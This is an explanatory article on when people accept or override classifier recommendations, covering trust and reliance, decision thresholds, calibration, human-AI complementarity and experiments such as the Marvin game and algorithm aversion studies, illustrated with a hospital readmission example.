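# Human trust in classifier recommendations: when people accept AI advice and when they override it

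## What it means to accept or override a recommendation

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as labelling a tumour malignant or benign, or predicting whether a borrower will repay or default. Doctors, judges and loan officers now often use classifiers as advisers. The classifier recommends an answer for each case, and a person makes the final decision. The person accepts the recommendation by adopting it as that decision, and overrides it by deciding on some other basis. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the law in some fields may forbid leaving the decision entirely to a machine. Another reason to keep a person involved is the hope that a person and a classifier, being good at different cases, will make fewer mistakes together than either would alone.

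The study of this choice grew out of older research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and began with cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See called these two kinds of failure misuse and disuse, terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had introduced in 1997. An autopilot flies the plane unless somebody steps in, whereas a classifier only advises, but people make similar mistakes with classifiers when they accept bad advice or reject good advice.

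### The decision cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe the work as a cycle that repeats for every case:

1. A case *x* arrives.
2. The classifier recommends an answer, *h(x)*, which may be wrong.
3. The person makes a decision, *u*.
4. An outcome follows. Bansal and colleagues score it as a reward, *r*, which depends on the decision taken, on the best decision available and on costs such as the person's time.

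The sum of the rewards over many cycles measures how well the person and the classifier do as a team. The person also learns from the outcomes when to trust the recommendations, but outside the laboratory those outcomes may come late or never. A hospital that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days has to wait a month to check the prediction. If the doctor acts on the prediction and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the patient never needed it.

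### A doctor and 1,000 patients

A special programme of care after discharge makes patients less likely to be readmitted to hospital, but it is expensive, so a doctor has to choose whom to enrol, with a classifier's prediction of readmission as advice. This scenario comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). The numbers below are invented for illustration. The doctor has 600 younger and 400 older patients, and a decision is right if it enrols a patient who would otherwise have been readmitted or leaves out one who would not.

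| Right decisions | 600 younger patients | 400 older patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 570 (95%) | 280 (70%) | 850 (85%) |
| Doctor alone | 510 (85%) | 340 (85%) | 850 (85%) |
| Doctor accepts on younger, overrides on older | 570 | 340 | 910 (91%) |
| Doctor overrides on younger, accepts on older | 510 | 280 | 790 (79%) |

The doctor and the classifier are each 85% accurate overall, but together they can reach 91% or fall to 79%, depending only on which recommendations the doctor accepts. A hospital that compared only the overall figures would see no obvious reason to combine them. Researchers call the 91% result synergy, or complementarity, meaning that the person with the classifier does better than either alone.

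Overall accuracy doesn't settle whether to accept or override a recommendation, and *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) gives a general reason why. Suppose two advisers each give an honest probability for a yes-or-no question, and a fixed rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following the more confident adviser, turns them into one answer. Unless the rule practically always follows the same adviser, it does worse than the less accurate adviser in some situations. The only safe exception is to defer to an adviser who is completely certain. Such a rule doesn't take into account which cases one adviser gets right and the other gets wrong. In the hospital, the patient's age provides a little of that information.

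### Advice first and own judgment first

The third step of the cycle can take two forms. With advice first, the person sees the recommendation along with the case and then decides. With own judgment first, the person commits to a provisional answer, then sees the recommendation and may revise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these "AI-first" and "human-first", while *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) calls them one-step and two-step workflows. The practical difference can be small. In the 2022 study, veterinary radiologists all looked at the same X-rays on the same kind of screen, but in one condition the program hid the classifier's estimates until the radiologist had entered a diagnosis and clicked a button. Psychologists who study advice call the own-judgment-first order a judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the final decision.

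The meaning of "override" depends on whether people see the recommendation before or after judging the case themselves. If they see it first, they override it by setting it aside and working out the case themselves, even if they reach the same answer as the classifier. People who judge the case first override the recommendation when it contradicts their answer and they keep their own. If it matches their answer, there is nothing to accept or override.

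The difference between these meanings is large enough to mislead anyone who counts overrides. Suppose the doctor's and the classifier's errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. On the 400 older patients, both will then be right on 238 and both wrong on 18. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree on all 256 of these and disagree on the other 144. A doctor who gets the advice first and works out every older patient's case afresh has overridden it 400 times, though the hospital's files will show only 144 decisions that differ from the recommendation. A doctor who judges first has to choose between that judgment and the classifier's only in those 144 cases. Overriding takes the first doctor the effort of solving the case, and the second the effort of dealing with a contradiction.

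Because agreement reveals so little, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that their final decision follows the classifier when the classifier's answer differs from their own.

Treating every response as either accepting or overriding is a simplification, because people can move part of the way towards a numerical recommendation. For example, a doctor might first put a patient's risk at 20%, see the classifier's estimate of 40% and settle on 30%. The two categories work well enough for a decision such as enrolment, which has no halfway point.

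### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers who study classifiers often define trust more narrowly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, treats it as a subjective belief about how well the system performs and leaves aside whether the system is fair or moral. In this sense, a doctor who thinks the classifier will be right about 95% of the time on younger patients trusts it highly for those patients.

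Reliance is what the person does. If the doctor adopts 580 of the 600 recommendations for younger patients, the doctor is relying on them, whatever he or she believes about them. Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who, after a bad experience with a program that predicts reoffending, distrusts it but still bases sentences on it, for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. A hospital questionnaire that measures how much doctors trust the classifier therefore does not measure what they do with its advice.

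Trust can also vary from one kind of case to another. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that follows the abilities of particular parts of a system and not just the system as a whole. The doctor in the example needs something like this, because a single level of trust, even one that matches the overall 85% exactly, gives no reason to treat recommendations for older patients differently from those for younger ones.

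### Error boundary and mental model

A classifier's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates cases by what the classifier recommends. In the hospital, the decision boundary separates the patients the classifier would enrol from those it would leave out, and there will be mistakes in both groups. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues imagine a readmission classifier that is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. Its error boundary separates those young patients from the rest, and a doctor who knew this could correct every mistake.

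Few boundaries are so clean. The classifier in the example is wrong on 30 younger and 120 older patients. Age indicates where mistakes are common, but not which patients the classifier gets wrong.

A person's mental model of the classifier is their own picture of its error boundary. "Fine for younger patients, shaky for older ones" is a crude mental model, but good enough to produce the 91%. People build such models largely from the outcomes they see, using the facts they have, which may not be the facts the classifier uses. A doctor may know that a patient never takes the prescribed tablets, which the electronic record doesn't show, while the classifier has the latest trends in the patient's test results. The doctor's mental model may then distinguish cases using facts the classifier lacks, and miss distinctions that depend on data the doctor cannot see.

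A person's accept region is the set of cases on which they will accept the recommendation, and their override region is the rest. Both regions depend on the person's mental model of the classifier, their confidence in their own judgment, and the effort an override takes. For example, two doctors may both think the classifier is unreliable for older patients, but the one with twenty minutes per patient overrides its recommendations in those cases, while the one with four minutes accepts them.

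### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the classifier recommends leaving out an older patient who will come back and the doctor follows that advice. Underreliance is overriding a correct recommendation, as when the classifier correctly flags a patient and the doctor decides against enrolment. When the doctor makes a judgment before seeing the recommendation, every disagreement over a yes-or-no question ends in one of four ways. The labels in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), and the counts cover the 144 older patients on whom the doctor and classifier differ.

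| | Doctor keeps own answer | Doctor switches to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right, doctor's first answer wrong (42 patients) | Detrimental overriding (underreliance) | Correct adherence |
| Recommendation wrong, doctor's first answer right (102 patients) | Corrective overriding | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) |

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use eight patterns because they include cases where the person and the classifier agree at first. Some of these are odd, such as a doctor who abandons an answer that the classifier has just confirmed. The 18 older patients on whom both are wrong are more awkward. If the doctor's answer stands, a wrong recommendation has become the final decision, which is overreliance under what Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call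 the traditional view. Researchers who look only at changes of mind leave such patients out, since the doctor would have made the same mistake without the classifier.

Both terms also depend on hindsight. A doctor who overrides the classifier on all the older patients gains 102 right decisions and loses 42, which raises the total from 280 to 340. By the definition, the 42 are underreliance. But if age is all the doctor has to go on, the doctor cannot identify those 42 beforehand, and overriding on all the older patients was the best available policy. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition for this reason. They would compare the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and separate two faults: following the classifier too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong cases. Someone who misjudges how good the classifier is may only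 need to learn its accuracy, but that will not help someone who already knows the accuracy and cannot tell which recommendations to follow. The simple definitions are still useful for counting mistakes, as long as readers do not assume that each mistake was the doctor's fault.

### Calibrated confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence value to each recommendation, such as "readmission, 80%". Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence, 80 should be correct.

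A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without helping a doctor decide which recommendations to accept. The classifier in the example is right about 850 of the 1,000 patients, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it showed 85% for every patient, but the doctor couldn't tell which recommendations were more likely to be wrong. If it showed 95% for each younger patient and 70% for each older one, it would also be calibrated, with the same recommendations and the same accuracy, and the doctor could see that the recommendations for older patients needed more care.

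Even this better display has a limit for a doctor who has already formed an opinion. As Peng and colleagues point out, a probability that is calibrated over all cases may not stay calibrated once someone else's answer is known. The classifier is right on 70% of the older patients, but on only 42 (29%) of the 144 where the doctor disagrees. Among the younger patients, on the same assumption of independent mistakes, its accuracy falls from the displayed 95% to about 77% where the doctor disagrees, which is still high enough to make switching the better bet.

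## Work out when accepting is better than overriding

A doctor who sees a classifier's recommendation before studying the case can accept it with almost no effort, or spend time on the case and perhaps reach a better answer. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues put the value of a correct decision, the harm of a mistake and the effort of an override on a single scale. They then calculate how confident the classifier must be before a rational person should accept its recommendation.

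### The threshold

A correct decision adds 1 to the person's payoff, and a mistake subtracts β (beta), which is at least 1. Working the case out subtracts a further λ (lambda), whether or not the answer is right. The person can accept the recommendation without this deduction.

| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Override | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right, and *a* the probability that the person will be right after working the case out. The threshold follows in four steps:

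1. Accepting earns 1 with probability *p* and loses β otherwise, so its expected utility is *p* − (1 − *p*)β, or (1 + β)*p* − β.
2. Overriding has the expected utility *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ, or (1 + β)*a* − β − λ.
3. Accepting is at least as good as overriding when (1 + β)*p* − β ≥ (1 + β)*a* − β − λ.
4. Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β leaves *p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *c*. If the classifier's confidence is calibrated, the person can use the displayed confidence as *p*, accept the recommendation when *p* is at least *c*, and override it when *p* is lower.

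Turning a mistake into a correct decision is worth 1 + β, because it gains the reward of 1 and avoids the penalty of β. The term λ/(1 + β) is therefore the improvement in accuracy needed to justify the effort of an override. With β = 3 and λ = 0.1, for example, working the case out is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The threshold divides the cases into an accept region and an override region. In the accept region, the team does better the more often the classifier is right. In the override region, the team's expected utility is (1 + β)*a* − β − λ whatever the classifier recommends, because the person ignores the advice. One might therefore train a classifier on the team's expected utility instead of on accuracy.

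### How the threshold moves

| Person's accuracy, *a* | Cost of a mistake, β | Cost of overriding, λ | Threshold, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | about 0.92 |

People who are less accurate should accept more recommendations. On a yes-or-no question, a classifier's confidence in its answer is always at least 50%. So with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, anyone who is right 75% of the time or less should accept every recommendation.

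More serious mistakes raise the threshold, but never above *a*, the person's own accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time should accept a recommendation that is 85% likely to be right, however serious a mistake would be. The threshold rises because the effort of overriding matters less when the stakes are high, and it stops at *a* because higher stakes don't make the person more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues tested the rule on real records with a simulated person who was always right, using λ = 0.5 and β = 1. This person would score 0.5 per case by working out every case. On records of criminal defendants, a simple classifier predicted reoffending with 67% accuracy, so accepting all its recommendations would score about 0.34. Following the threshold scored 0.52. For deaths in hospital, where the classifier was 88% accurate, accepting everything would score about 0.76 and following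 the threshold scored 0.80. On both sets of records, following the threshold did slightly better than either accepting every recommendation or working out every case.

### The readmission example

Suppose that a mistake about enrolment lowers the doctor's payoff by β = 3 and that working out a patient's case lowers it by λ = 0.1. The doctor decides correctly for 85% of patients, so the threshold for accepting the classifier's recommendation is an accuracy of 0.85 − 0.1/4 = 0.825. The classifier is 95% accurate on younger patients and 70% accurate on older ones, so the doctor should accept its recommendations for younger patients and override them for older ones.

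| Policy | Right decisions per 1,000 | Utility per case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 850 | 0.40 |
| Override everything | 850 | 0.30 |
| Accept on younger, override on older | 910 | 0.60 |
| Override on younger, accept on older | 790 | 0.10 |

Each utility is four times the accuracy, minus 3, minus the doctor's average effort per patient. For the best policy, this is 4 × 0.91 − 3 − 0.04. The average effort is 0.04 because the doctor makes an effort of 0.1 on 40% of the patients. The first two policies differ only in the doctor's effort.

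The best policy changes if the doctor's time becomes more valuable. Overriding on the 400 older patients prevents 60 mistakes, and preventing each one is worth 4, for a total of 240. The effort reduces that benefit by 40 at λ = 0.1 and by 240 at λ = 0.6. From λ = 0.6 on, accepting on older patients is rational, even though the doctor would be right more often. Accepting advice from a weaker adviser is therefore not necessarily an error.

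The patients may see it differently, since mistakes rise from 90 to 150 per 1,000 when the doctor stops overriding. Whether the extra mistakes are worth accepting depends on what λ stands for. If the time saved goes to other patients who need it, the hospital should count it as the doctor does, but it may not want to if the doctor is merely tired of the task.

The calculation also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Leaving out a patient who later returns may do far more harm than enrolling one who would have been fine, and a hospital that thinks so needs to weight the two mistakes differently.

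### When accuracy varies from case to case

Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case. If accuracy varies, each kind of case has its own threshold. Suppose the doctor has known half of the older patients for years and is right about 95% of them, but about only 75% of the rest, and that λ is 0.3. The doctor's average accuracy of 85% would give a threshold of 0.775, and the doctor would override the classifier for all older patients. The separate thresholds are 0.875 for the familiar patients and 0.675 for the others, so the doctor should accept the classifier's recommendations for the unfamiliar older patients.

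Setting effort aside, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) examine in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* when differences in accuracy across cases allow a human and an algorithm to do better together than either would alone. In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types. The doctor's share of influence on the final grade is called the weight.

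| | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the wrong party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Relying mostly on the better party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The same weights, more uneven errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last team beats the algorithm alone. In the second row the doctor already leans the right way, but each party's strengths are too slight to make up for the doctor's larger average error. Donahue and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. When the algorithm is better on average, synergy requires that

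(*H* − *A*) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with the algorithm's relative weakness.

Here *H* and *A* are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and the covariance measures how much the person's weight rises on the kinds of case where the algorithm is unusually weak compared with the person. The left side is 0.125 in both the second and third rows, while the right side is 0.10 in the second and 0.175 in the third. If the person has the same weight everywhere, the covariance is zero and synergy is impossible, so a doctor who accepts a random half of all recommendations does no better than the better party alone. Synergy is possible even when both parties find the same cases hard. For example, a doctor with errors of 1.48 and 0.02 on the two types of case and an algorithm with errors of 0.53 and 0.47 both do worse on the first type, but with the same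 weights they again reach an average error of 0.45.

### When the classifier is better on every kind of case

If the classifier is at least as accurate as the person on every kind of case, *p* is never below *a*, and so never below the threshold. The person should then accept every recommendation, because overriding takes effort and, on average, cannot improve the decision. Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible in this situation, although the team may still do better than the person alone. This also means that a team with synergy cannot improve on the unaided person for every group. In the hospital, the policy that gets 910 decisions right is exactly as accurate for older patients as the doctor alone.

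Whether accepting is better than overriding depends largely on how finely one divides the cases. A classifier could be more accurate than the doctor in both age groups and still be wrong about the patients who never take their tablets. If the doctor can recognise those patients, the doctor is better than the classifier on their cases.

Campagner and colleagues give a test that doesn't require a list of the kinds of case. If the classifier is more accurate overall and the person never changes an answer on which the two agree, the team beats the classifier exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. In one of the studies they analysed, radiologists judged knee scans with 76% accuracy and then saw recommendations that were 80% accurate. The radiologists kept their own answer against the recommendation 440 times and were right 202 times, less than half. Their final accuracy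 was 77%, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

### When confidence is not what it seems

The threshold works only if the displayed confidence can be used as *p*. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a program that states a 40% chance of an event when the real chance is 20%, and a 60% chance when the real chance is 80%. In both cases the program is 60% confident in its answer but right 80% of the time. A person with *a* = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and β = 1 has a threshold of 0.65, so they would override and earn 0.3 per case, when accepting would earn 0.6. Someone who sees enough outcomes can learn the real chance behind each stated one and correct for the difference.

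Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the readmission classifier showed 90% for older patients, the doctor would accept every recommendation and earn 0.40 instead of 0.60. People often know that a classifier's confidence is somewhat off, but not in which direction. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) proposes the threshold that minimizes the worst-case loss relative to the best threshold in hindsight. This threshold differs from the one that is best under perfect calibration.

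Bansal and colleagues warn that their rule can be dangerous in practice. A person who follows it stops thinking about high-confidence cases, so nobody is checking those cases if conditions change and the classifier begins to fail on them.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead a doctor who has evidence of their own, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. The invented numbers below illustrate how, with 50 patients in each cell.

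| | Classifier shows 40% risk | Classifier shows 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor not worried | 5 return | 40 return |
| Doctor worried | 35 return | 20 return |

The classifier is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients in the first column return and 60 of the 100 in the second. The doctor's worry is informative too, since 55 of the patients who worry the doctor return, compared with 45 of the others. But among the patients who worry the doctor, a higher score goes with a lower risk. To enrol everyone who is more likely than not to return, the doctor would have to enrol the patients in this group with the lower score and leave out those with the higher one. A doctor who trusts a score more when it is higher would not do that. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every policy that follows this sensible-looking rule does worse than the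 best one, but they don't show how common those situations are.

Their remedy is to calibrate the classifier separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. It would then show 70% and 40% for the two groups of worrying patients, and the doctor could safely follow the higher number. The classifier needs the doctor's opinion as an input before it displays anything, so this remedy suits settings where the doctor judges first.

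### When people do not follow the threshold

People will not apply the threshold perfectly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest modelling a person who accepts above it only with some probability. If the doctor accepts 90% of the recommendations for younger patients and needlessly works out the rest, utility in the readmission example falls from 0.60 to 0.57. Random lapses of this size do far less harm than getting the two age groups the wrong way round.

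A person may also care about things other than outcomes and effort. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) deals with decision-makers who are worse off simply for contradicting a recommendation, for instance because doing so triggers an audit. They follow the advice too often. In the readmission example, an expected penalty of 0.5 for every override, on top of the 0.1 for effort, would be enough to make the doctor accept the recommendations for older patients. The doctor would be acting rationally, but the hospital would get 60 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, and the time saved would not be worth that.

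The model also assumes that a person either works a case out fully or not at all, but a doctor can order one more test or five. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), the person chooses how much to investigate after seeing the advice, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the investigation removes. The paper evaluates only the quality of the final decision. With only two possible states of the world, such as "will return" and "will not", advice never lowers that quality on average for a person who responds optimally.

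Advice can make decisions worse when there are three possible states. In the paper's example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or a condition that makes treatment harmful. Advice can leave the doctor sure enough to stop investigating, even though investigating would have improved the decision more than the advice does. As harmful advice gradually becomes more informative, decisions can get even worse before they start to improve.

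The reassuring result for two states depends on people being able to investigate as much or as little as they like. Under the all-or-nothing choice, a doctor who is right 85% of the time, with β = 3 and λ = 0.3, would accept every recommendation from a classifier that has an 80% chance of being right on each case, so decisions would get worse even on a yes-or-no question.

### Combining the advice with one's own evidence

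Accepting and overriding both mean using one source and discarding the other, which can waste information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a classifier each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has examined the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, probably too low to justify treatment. If both have examined the patient using independent evidence and both results are positive, the chance is 83%. A rule for choosing between the two results would not account for this increase, because the results are the same.

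Amin and colleagues show that when someone combines their own judgment with advice, the benefit of the advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using it badly. This holds for common ways of scoring estimates, such as squared error. An ideal reasoner incurs no penalty, so seeing advice never makes them worse off.

One realistic way advice can make people less accurate is by leading them to count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and a classifier have both read the same blood test, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Amin and colleagues model the person and the classifier as each averaging clues from a common pool, and assume that the person treats the two averages as independent. In this model, advice always helps if the person already has fewer than half of the classifier's clues. If the person has more than half, advice from a weak classifier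 makes their estimates worse.

Their formulas give exact limits. If a person's own evidence is as precise as the general background knowledge about such cases, and they already have two thirds of the classifier's clues, the advice makes them do worse until the classifier is about 0.67 times as precise as they are. Between 0.67 and about 1.11 times, there is synergy, meaning the person with advice does better than either alone. Beyond that range, the classifier does better alone, but only because the person misuses the advice. An ideal reasoner with any clues the classifier lacked would always improve on its performance. If the person already has more than three quarters of the classifier's clues, synergy is impossible at any level of precision.

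### How much a person can add

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, calculate the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get from a classifier's predictions alone, then the payoff from the predictions and a person's judgments together. The difference is the most anyone could gain by adding those judgments, whatever method they use to combine them.

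In the hospital example, suppose the ideal decision-maker knows each patient's age group and both answers, and that the doctor's and classifier's mistakes are independent. The best policy is still to choose between the two answers by age group, which gets 910 decisions right per 1,000 patients, compared with 850 for accepting everything. The doctor's judgments add at most those 60 correct decisions, worth 0.24 per case. Subtracting 0.04 for the effort of judging the older patients leaves the best policy 0.20 ahead of accepting everything. If the most a person's judgments can add is close to zero, better training in when to override cannot help much, and the person would need new information about the case to do better.

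Someone who knew exactly how reliable the classifier and their own judgment were could use any new information in the classifier's predictions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what is possible for someone who knows only that the predictions have at least some minimum connection with the truth. That person can be sure of gaining from the advice if the classifier's errors are unrelated to their own or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a more reliable classifier or a less reliable person, in proportion to how strongly the errors are correlated.

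Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, on real forecasting questions and social science results. People and models tended to err in the same direction. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

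## Find out where people trust the classifier

To apply the threshold, a doctor needs to estimate how likely the classifier is to be right about the current patient. A calibrated confidence value would help, but many classifiers give no confidence value or a misleading one. The doctor then relies on a mental model of the classifier, built from prior expectations and remembered results. Two doctors who use the same classifier may therefore trust it on different patients. For the arrangement to work, the hospital has to find out which patients each doctor trusts it on.

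### Expectations before any experience

People tend to expect a lot from an AI system they have never seen at work. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered trivia questions in sets of 12. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or a language model about as accurate as the human partners. Workers who never saw the real scores estimated, on average, that an AI partner had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, and a human partner only 0.8 more. The others saw the real scores after each set and adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets, but little after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than people who had done equally well.

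When people don't know how an AI will behave, they also guess from what they already know. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues gave players of the strategy game StarCraft II an AI helper that they could use or ignore. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience and expected the helper to behave like the computer opponents in commercial games. These expectations were often badly wrong, and the researchers found no significant improvement when players used the helper without explanations of its behaviour.

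### The Marvin game

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn an error boundary from experience. Players in their game decide whether each object on a factory line is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer, which the player can accept or override by pressing a button that computes the right answer. The rule that makes an object defective is random, so players cannot get better at inspecting objects and can earn more only by learning when Marvin errs.

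| | Marvin right | Marvin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

Accepting pays off only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, because one mistake cancels the gains from four successes. The threshold formula gives the same figure. With 4 cents as the unit, β = 4 and pressing the button uses up the whole reward (λ = 1). The computed answer is always right (*a* = 1), so the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

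Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 Mechanical Turk workers for each version of the game, then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were clicking carelessly. Some of the workers they dropped may have been paying attention but failed to find the pattern, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. This matters less for comparisons between versions.

On average, the remaining workers came closer to the best possible score as the rounds went by, but individual progress could be uneven. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. This mental model was over-fitted, meaning that it covered only some of the cases where Marvin erred. The worker kept accepting wrong recommendations for small blue circles, eventually learned to override those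 too, and then made a mistake on another small red one. The worker then began to treat all small circles alike and stopped making mistakes. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

The opposite mistake is to over-generalise the mental model, for example by distrusting Marvin on every small object. This mistake costs less in this game, because each needless override gives up 4 cents, while accepting a wrong recommendation loses 16.

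### Patterns that are easy or hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied three things about the game, including the complexity of the error boundary. Workers scored higher when Marvin's mistakes fell into a single group, such as red squares, than when they fell into two, such as red squares and small circles. The researchers varied the colours and shapes between workers so that an easily noticed pattern would not distort the comparison.

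Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because workers had more patterns to rule out. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 two-feature groups such as "red and square", and six allow 60. For a given number of features, though, workers did better when more of them defined the group, as with "small red circles" compared with "circles". Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. So a pattern that takes longer to describe can still be easier to work with, provided it is a single narrow group.

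The largest difference came from random errors. In the versions below, the "problem group" is the set of objects on which Marvin usually errs.

| Error rate in the problem group | Error rate elsewhere | Workers choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose over time towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% |

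Workers could still learn when to trust Marvin if it was sometimes right within the problem group, although the less consistent errors made this harder. They hardly improved when Marvin also made occasional mistakes outside that group. Those mistakes made the evidence of the pattern noisier and left workers with less to gain from learning it, which may partly explain the result. With a 15% error rate outside the problem group, accepting Marvin's recommendations there earns an average of only 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never errs there.

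However a person divides cases into two groups, a real classifier usually makes mistakes in both. The readmission classifier is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, a much smaller difference than between 15% and 85%. A doctor who learns the outcomes of ten older patients has about a 15% chance of seeing at most one mistake. The classifier would then seem at least 90% accurate on older patients, and the doctor would accept recommendations they should override.

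Errors can also seem random to a doctor who lacks some of the classifier's data. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose the classifier with simpler, more consistent errors when accuracy is similar, and sometimes even when that classifier is slightly less accurate. They also suggest that people could handle a more complex error pattern if they had a tool for recording the errors seen so far.

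These experiments used few workers and very artificial objects, and nobody seems to have followed them up on a large scale. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still reports that little research compares different patterns of AI error.

### Aversion and appreciation

People who can choose whether to use an algorithm at all may abandon it after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten new students or on the model's.

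Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, although it was more accurate than the people were. This held even for those who had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The researchers explain that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They call the reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

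Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues measured the weight on advice, which is how far people moved towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

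weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after advice from other people. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so those who moved further ended up closer to the right answer.

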